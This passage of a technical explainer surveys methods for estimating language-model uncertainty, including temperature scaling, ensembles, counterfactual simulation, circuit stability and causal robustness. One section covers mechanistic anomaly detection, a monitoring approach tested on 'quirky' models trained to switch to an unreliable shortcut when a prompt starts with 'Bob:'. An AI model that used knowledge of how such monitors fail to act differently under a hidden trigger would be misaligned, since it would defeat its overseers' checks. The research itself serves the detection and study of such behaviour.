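A signal of epistemic uncertainty should depend on whether the model knows the particular fact a question asks for. In the Karpathy example, the known-entity features responded to the name instead. Style can also affect whether a model says "I don't know". In another attribution graph from Anthropic, Claude was more likely to say this when playing a preschool child, even though it would normally have known the answer.

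Familiarity and epistemic uncertainty can also differ in principle. Suppose a classifier trains on an unlimited number of images of cats and dogs. As Li and colleagues point out, the data would leave no doubt about which weights are best, so the classifier's epistemic uncertainty, usually defined as uncertainty about the weights, would vanish. Aeroplanes would still be unfamiliar to the classifier, but even a perfect measure of its epistemic uncertainty would not detect that.

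Uncertainty about a hidden state is epistemic in a narrower sense, since more text can reduce it. But it concerns the state of a process whose rules the network has already learned, not whether those rules are right. If the printing machine began to switch modes half the time, a network trained on its earlier output would probably keep updating its belief at the old rate, which would make the belief wrong without any sign of the error in the belief itself.

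The judgement that Gemma stores after an answer is the best candidate for a signal of missing knowledge, because it depends on the answer as well as the question. It might still mostly reflect how familiar the subject is. Comparing questions about famous people that Gemma cannot answer with questions about obscure people that it can would help separate these explanations. If the judgement tracks knowledge, it should be lower for the famous people.

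## Designing uncertainty estimates from known mechanisms

Warnings of likely errors are most useful on unfamiliar inputs, where networks tend to make more mistakes. The usual methods for estimating uncertainty need no knowledge of a network's mechanism, and developers often tune them on familiar inputs.

### Standard methods

The simplest estimate is the probability a network gives to its own answer. Developers often adjust it by temperature scaling, which divides the network's scores by a number, T, before converting them into probabilities. If two options score 3 and 0, the first gets 95 per cent at T = 1 and 73 per cent at T = 3. A developer picks the T that best matches confidence to accuracy on examples with known answers, then uses the same T for every new input.

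The best temperature for familiar inputs can be a poor choice for new ones. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether an item's price fell within a given range. On ordinary prompts, the probability of the output separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC-ROC of 0.79 at temperature T = 1 and 0.80 at T = 2. When they changed the currency symbol, the AUC-ROC fell to 0.63 at T = 1 and to 0.50, no better than guessing, at T = 2.

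Calibration examples may also not reveal the rule that will cause the errors. Someone calibrating one of the first-bracket classifiers on familiar strings would aim for about 99 per cent confidence. If the intended rule was correct nesting, the classifier might later assign that same confidence to answers that were wrong almost half the time.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different starting weights. Dropout is an alternative that takes less compute, running one network several times with random units switched off. *VOICE* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) describes both as ways to estimate uncertainty from how much the outputs vary.

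Disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that every member of an ensemble makes. The bracket classifier results suggest when this would happen, although this is an inference and not a test of ensembles. An ensemble of the one-layer networks that accepted every unfamiliar string would be unanimous and, if the intended rule was nesting, always wrong. An ensemble of the more varied three-layer networks would often disagree. If each of five members independently has probability *q* of learning the wrong rule, all five learn it with probability *q*⁵, which is 3 per cent for *q* = 0.5 but 59 per cent for *q* = 0.9. Members should therefore tend to share a wrong rule when something they have in common favours it, such as their architecture, training data or weight decay. Mixing architectures might help, but the members would still share any misleading pattern in the data.

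A Bayesian neural network treats its weights as uncertain. It starts with a probability for each possible setting of the weights, called the prior, and updates these probabilities according to how well each setting fits the training data. Its prediction is an average over all the settings. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, made this calculation exact by allowing only a finite list of settings for the inner layers. The distribution of the output *y* for a new input *x* is then

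p(*y* | *x*, data) = sum over settings *j* of p(*j* | data) × p(*y* | *x*, data, *j*).

Researchers have constructed parameter settings that fitted the training data equally well but predicted clearly different outputs for a new input. Averaging over all plausible settings is usually impractical, so a common shortcut uses one good setting and others close to it, which can hide the disagreement. For the sequence 2, 4, 8, suppose one rule doubles each number and predicts 16, while another adds 2, then 4, then 6 and predicts 14. If each rule has probability one half and its prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1, the full average has a standard deviation of about 1, but a shortcut that found only the doubling rule would give 0.1.

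Fisher and Marzouk drew their test inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, so they did not measure what happens under distribution shift. The problem is likely to be worse there, because the training data constrain the predictions less, so the predictions depend more on the prior. If the prior gives almost no probability to the correct rule, even an exact calculation can give a wrong prediction with high confidence.

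### Counterfactual simulation

Huang and colleagues tried a different method, called counterfactual simulation. If researchers know an internal step that a model uses to answer a type of question correctly, they can check whether the model still carries it out on a new question.

One of their tasks gives the model a sentence containing two names, one of which appears twice, and asks for the other. Earlier research had found that language models solve this partly by representing the position of the correct name, as first or second. The method uses that variable as follows:

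1. Researchers take questions that the model answered correctly and search for directions in its activations that carry the position. In this model they found them in layers 9 to 12, at the last token of the repeated name's second appearance.
2. They run the model on the test question and record its activity along those directions.
3. They copy this activity into the same place in a verified question, meaning one the model has already answered correctly. They leave its other activity at that place unchanged and let the model finish.
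4. They work out which answer the verified question should now produce, and check whether the model gives it.

They repeat the last two steps with *k* verified questions. The score is

score = (1/*k*) × sum over *i* of [answer to verified question *i* after the swap = expected answer *i*],

where each bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Another version replaces the count with the probability of the expected tokens, which avoids having to extract an answer from the text.

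Suppose the test question is "Then, Li Bai and Du Fu were working at the library. Du Fu decided to give a book to", and the model answers "Li Bai", the first name. (The experiment used Chinese poets' names, written in Chinese.) In one verified question, Anna and Tom are working at a shop, and Anna decides to give someone a ring. The model normally answers "Tom", the second name. Copying in the position from the test question should make it answer "Anna", even though that is wrong. If this happens in 15 of 16 verified questions, the score is 0.94. If the model had reached "Li Bai" in some other way, the copied activity might not carry a clear position, and many of the verified questions would keep their usual answers.

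The expected position can come from the test question or from the model's answer. Anyone who works it out from the question already knows the right answer and doesn't need an estimate. If it comes from the model's answer, the check can detect answers that don't follow from the internal position, but it can't detect cases where the model represents the wrong position and answers accordingly.

### Results on five tasks

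Besides names and prices, the tasks were to give the country a city is in, to answer multiple-choice questions from a broad exam called MMLU, and to follow an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter. For each task, Huang and colleagues made two changes that left the correct procedure the same but made the model less accurate. They then tested each estimate on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. These are five of the ten results, with the best version of each method:

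| Task | Change | Model's accuracy | AUC-ROC of output confidence | AUC-ROC of counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Prices | new currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Cities | new examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| MMLU | added a distracting option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter | rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.772 |

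Counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of the 10 shifted settings, and it raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods, including probes trained to recognise wrong answers. On the names task, a probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.822 on ordinary prompts but 0.444 on rephrased ones, which is worse than guessing.

In the city task, a more damaging shift lowered the score for confidence but not for counterfactual simulation. The prompt contained two worked examples, both with cities from the same country. With Vietnamese cities, the model was 89 per cent accurate, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 per cent and the score for confidence fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

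Counterfactual simulation has less of an advantage when researchers know less about the mechanism. On ordinary MMLU questions, it scored 0.785, behind output confidence at 0.810. The exam covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and the only mechanism Huang and colleagues could use was the one for selecting an option. The variable in that mechanism can show whether the model has settled on an option, but not whether the choice rests on knowledge of the subject. Counterfactual simulation still scored higher than output confidence when they added a fifth option stating that the correct answer was A, perhaps because this change interferes with the selection step.

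Someone must therefore propose a mechanism and locate it before the method can be used. The method doesn't need examples of wrong answers, which can be hard to collect, but each estimate takes *k* extra runs of the model. Huang and colleagues did not try it on a 70-billion-parameter model because it would have taken too much computation. They also tested value probing, which takes less computation but generally did worse. Value probing trains a classifier to read the variable's value and uses the classifier's confidence as the score.

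### A second test, on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied both methods to models judging their own programs. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote solutions to programming problems and then gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each was correct. The verdicts had balanced accuracies of only 57 to 74 per cent, so it would be useful to identify the wrong ones. The researchers fitted each estimate on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on programs in another.

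For Qwen, counterfactual simulation and value probing both averaged 0.728, compared with 0.668 for an ordinary probe and 0.643 for output confidence. Value probing beat the best non-causal method by an average of 0.042, a small but statistically significant lead. For gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant lead. The methods did not transfer reliably between two collections of programming problems. Estimates fitted to Qwen's verdicts on algorithmic puzzles scored below 0.5 on practical tasks, where output confidence scored 0.552.

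For Qwen, the benefit came from the directions the researchers had located. Value probing scored 0.70 to 0.75 when it read those six directions, but only 0.48 to 0.61 when it read six random ones. It did as well as counterfactual simulation without needing the extra runs, so the swaps added nothing.

However, a successful swap did not guarantee a useful estimate. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the located activity changed the verdict as intended more than 90 per cent of the time, but value probing in those layers scored only 0.52 to 0.58. Huang and colleagues saw a similar result in early layers, where a model may compute a variable easily whether or not its final answer is right. The variable in the code study was the verdict itself, so a successful swap shows where the model represents its decision, but not whether it examined the program properly. A variable from earlier in the reasoning,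 such as whether the program handles an empty list, might be more informative, but researchers would first have to find it.

### Predicting an answer or identifying a rule

In the bracket classifiers, some attention heads predicted which rule a network would follow, even though ablating them suggested that they worked against that rule. Huang and colleagues found that causal features were the most robust predictors, but the two studies predicted different things. The bracket study compared whole networks, and a side effect of learning a rule can help identify the networks that learned it. Huang and colleagues compared individual answers from one model. A model has the same heads for every answer, so the presence of a particular head cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. An uncertainty estimate for individual answers needs a measurement that varies between inputs and changes when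 the computation goes wrong.

Non-causal activity can still help estimate uncertainty about individual answers. On the city task with new examples in the prompt, a probe that read only activity outside the located variable scored 0.837, well above the score for output confidence. It did much worse elsewhere, scoring 0.541 on Chinese names. Such a probe may be useful for one kind of shift, but we can't tell which kind from its performance on familiar inputs.

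### Detecting an unusual internal reason

Counterfactual simulation requires a specific mechanism, but mechanistic anomaly detection, a problem that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano introduced, doesn't require anyone to describe the model's reasons for its outputs. The task is to start with a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves normally, and flag a new output if the model seems to have produced it for a different internal reason.

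Researchers have tested this on "quirky" models, which have learned to answer as accurately as they can when a prompt begins with "Alice:" and to use a fixed but unreliable shortcut when it begins with "Bob:". The detector gets only Alice's answers in advance and must then pick out Bob's. Bob's answers are sometimes right, so the detector has to recognise a different way of answering, not just a wrong answer.

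*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes an early detector. It collects the outputs of probes on every layer into one list of numbers, *x*, and calculates how far the list is from the typical list for Alice's easy questions:

distance = √((*x* − *m*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*)).

Here *m* is the average list, and *C* records how much the numbers vary and how closely they move together. Suppose two layers' readings each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The distance is about 1.0 if both readings are 1 above average, but about 4.5 if one is 1 above and the other 1 below, even though neither reading is unusual alone. The detector can therefore flag inputs for which layers' normally similar readings differ.

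In *mad research update*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI reported an average AUC-ROC of 0.95 from a simple detection technique. In *mad research update 2*, the group reported that detection was much worse for Llama 3.1 8B than for Mistral 7B on tasks other than arithmetic, although it had trained both models in the same way. This was largely because Llama's average activations in the Alice and Bob contexts were closer together than Mistral's.

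It is also unclear how much mechanistic information improves anomaly detection. EleutherAI developed detectors that estimate how internal components affect the output, but its *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none consistently beat methods that use only activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many combinations of features and scoring rules. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and the paper suggests that the technique may for now suit only low-stakes uses.

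One reason may be that activations are the wrong thing to compare. Sharkey and colleagues point out that methods such as sparse autoencoders identify which features are active, whereas a mechanism is a computation carried out by the network's weights. They argue that anomaly detection first needs better ways to divide a network into mechanisms. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes using influence functions, which estimate how much two examples depend on the same weights. A test input would then be suspicious if it had little such overlap with any trusted example.

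Even a perfect detector of unusual mechanisms would catch only some errors. It might flag a bracket classifier whose old first-bracket rule had become active again, because that rule has little effect on familiar strings. But an image classifier that recognises fish by the fingers holding them might label a hand holding a shoe as a fish. The detector would miss this error because the classifier would be using its usual mechanism.

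### Fragile answers and inconsistent circuits

Another possible sign of uncertainty is how easily an internal change alters the answer. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, used a model's last ten layers to estimate which word it was most inclined to output. They then pushed the model's activity towards or away from that word, in steps of 1 per cent of the activity's size, until the answer's meaning changed. The answer's "causal robustness margin" is the smallest push that changed its meaning.

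Wrong answers had smaller average margins than right ones for all three models on all five question sets. The margin's AUC-ROC for detecting errors ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, and adding the margin to other estimates often improved them. For Gemma 3 12B on trivia, adding it to a measure of agreement between repeated answers raised the score from 0.653 to 0.752. But on medical questions, adding it to the model's token probabilities made the estimate slightly worse. Komanduri and colleagues did not test the margin under distribution shift.

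They also fine-tuned the models on facts about selected people, places and works, and expected the margins for those subjects to grow. In Qwen 2.5 7B the average margin for those subjects rose from 0.031 to 0.049, but the average for subjects left out of the fine-tuning also rose, from 0.030 to 0.046. Fine-tuning can apparently make answers harder to change without giving the model the relevant knowledge.

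A circuit-consistency score instead measures whether the parts of a known circuit are working together normally. *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency* (Krasnovsky, 2025) defines it as *E*/(1 + *D*), where *E* estimates how much more information the whole circuit carries than its parts do separately, and *D* measures the mismatch between connected components. The only evidence so far comes from a simulated circuit with six components, whose score fell as noise increased. The simulation also made the circuit's two branches less alike as noise increased, so the fall was partly a result of the simulation's design. Krasnovsky left tests on language models for later.

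The definition of *D* is also flawed because it compares each component's activity with what a single input to that component would produce. A component that correctly adds 3 and 4 to get 7 would therefore show a mismatch with both inputs. Even a better measure of consistency would show only that a circuit was working as usual, which could mean consistently applying the wrong rule.

### How uncertain the circuit is

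An uncertainty estimate based on a circuit also depends on whether researchers found the right circuit. They usually score each connection by its effect on many examples, average the scores, and keep the connections with the highest averages. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat the resulting circuit as an estimate from a sample and measure how much it varies.

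In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across inputs was about half its average. Exact calculation is slow, so researchers normally approximate these effects, and the standard deviation of the approximate values was often larger than their average. Méloux and colleagues then resampled the dataset with replacement 100 times and looked for the circuit again each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. For example, two circuits with 20 connections each, 14 of them shared, have an overlap of 14/26, or 0.54. Across three models and three simple language tasks, the average overlap was 0.561.

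Paraphrasing the prompts had a smaller effect, with an average overlap of about 0.80, but the researchers' choice of settings could have a large one. For one task in a small Llama model, changing the settings gave a circuit that had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets. Their measure counts all connections equally, so a circuit that fails this test might still have a stable core.

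The estimates in the code study varied too. When the researchers fitted counterfactual simulation for gpt-oss on C++ and tested it on Python, its score averaged 0.670 across three divisions of the problems, with a standard deviation of 0.168. A developer who tried only one division could have judged the method excellent or useless.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to keep only the stable parts. They delete examples at random, run an existing search method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component stays in the circuit only if the search selects it in nearly every run. The resulting circuit comes with a guarantee that it will not change if someone adds, removes or replaces up to *r* examples, where

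*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log(*p*), rounded down.

Here *p* is the chance of deleting each example and τ is the required share of runs. In the main image experiments, *p* was 0.6 and τ was 0.95. These values give log(0.55)/log(0.6) = 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one example, with 99.9 per cent confidence. Larger datasets allow more deletions and a stronger guarantee, which covered up to 59 changes in the paper's tests.

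The guarantee concerns the stability of the search, and a stable circuit can still be a poor explanation. Anani and colleagues found that certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and more accurate on unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult, they reached 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for ordinary circuits and 7 per cent for the full network. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit for crocodiles would score 100 per cent if it labelled every image a crocodile. The gap between the certified circuits and the full network is also a problem for uncertainty estimates, because a circuit that gives the right answer when the network gives a wrong one cannot explain the network's error. An estimate based on that circuit could miss the error.

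### Requirements for a practical estimate

A developer first has to decide what the estimate should detect. Detecting wrong answers from one model requires an internal quantity that changes when the computation fails. Claude's features for known names are a poor choice, because they can be active when the model has information about a person but not the fact being asked for. Detecting a wrong rule that the model applies consistently requires inputs on which that rule and the intended one give different answers, because counterfactual simulation and anomaly detection may both miss such a rule.

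The developer should choose the internal quantity by how well it predicts errors on held-out data, because the gpt-oss results show that successful swaps are not enough to justify the choice. Those data should include several kinds of shift, with some kept aside until the end. In the code study, an estimate that still worked after a change of programming language could fail on a new type of problem. Every comparison should include output confidence, since it takes almost no extra computation and sometimes predicts errors better than the internal quantity.

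A developer can account for uncertainty about the circuit by repeating the circuit search on resampled data and calculating the estimate with each resulting circuit. If five circuits give an answer scores between 0.92 and 0.96, the choice of circuit hardly matters. If the scores range from 0.20 to 0.95, their average could be misleading, and the system should treat the answer as unverified. This takes more compute, so it makes sense to run a lightweight probe on every answer and save the repeated swaps for doubtful or important ones.

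These scores also need converting into probabilities before anyone can act on them. A counterfactual-simulation score of 0.94 doesn't mean the answer has a 94 per cent chance of being right, and a conversion fitted to familiar inputs can fail under distribution shift, just as a fitted temperature can. A detector's false-alarm rate in use also depends on how often the model is wrong. Huang and colleagues tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but on ordinary price questions the model was right 96 per cent of the time. On 1,000 such questions, a detector that flags 90 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones would flag 36 of the 40 wrong answers and 96 of the 960 right ones, so nearly three quarters of its warnings would be false alarms.
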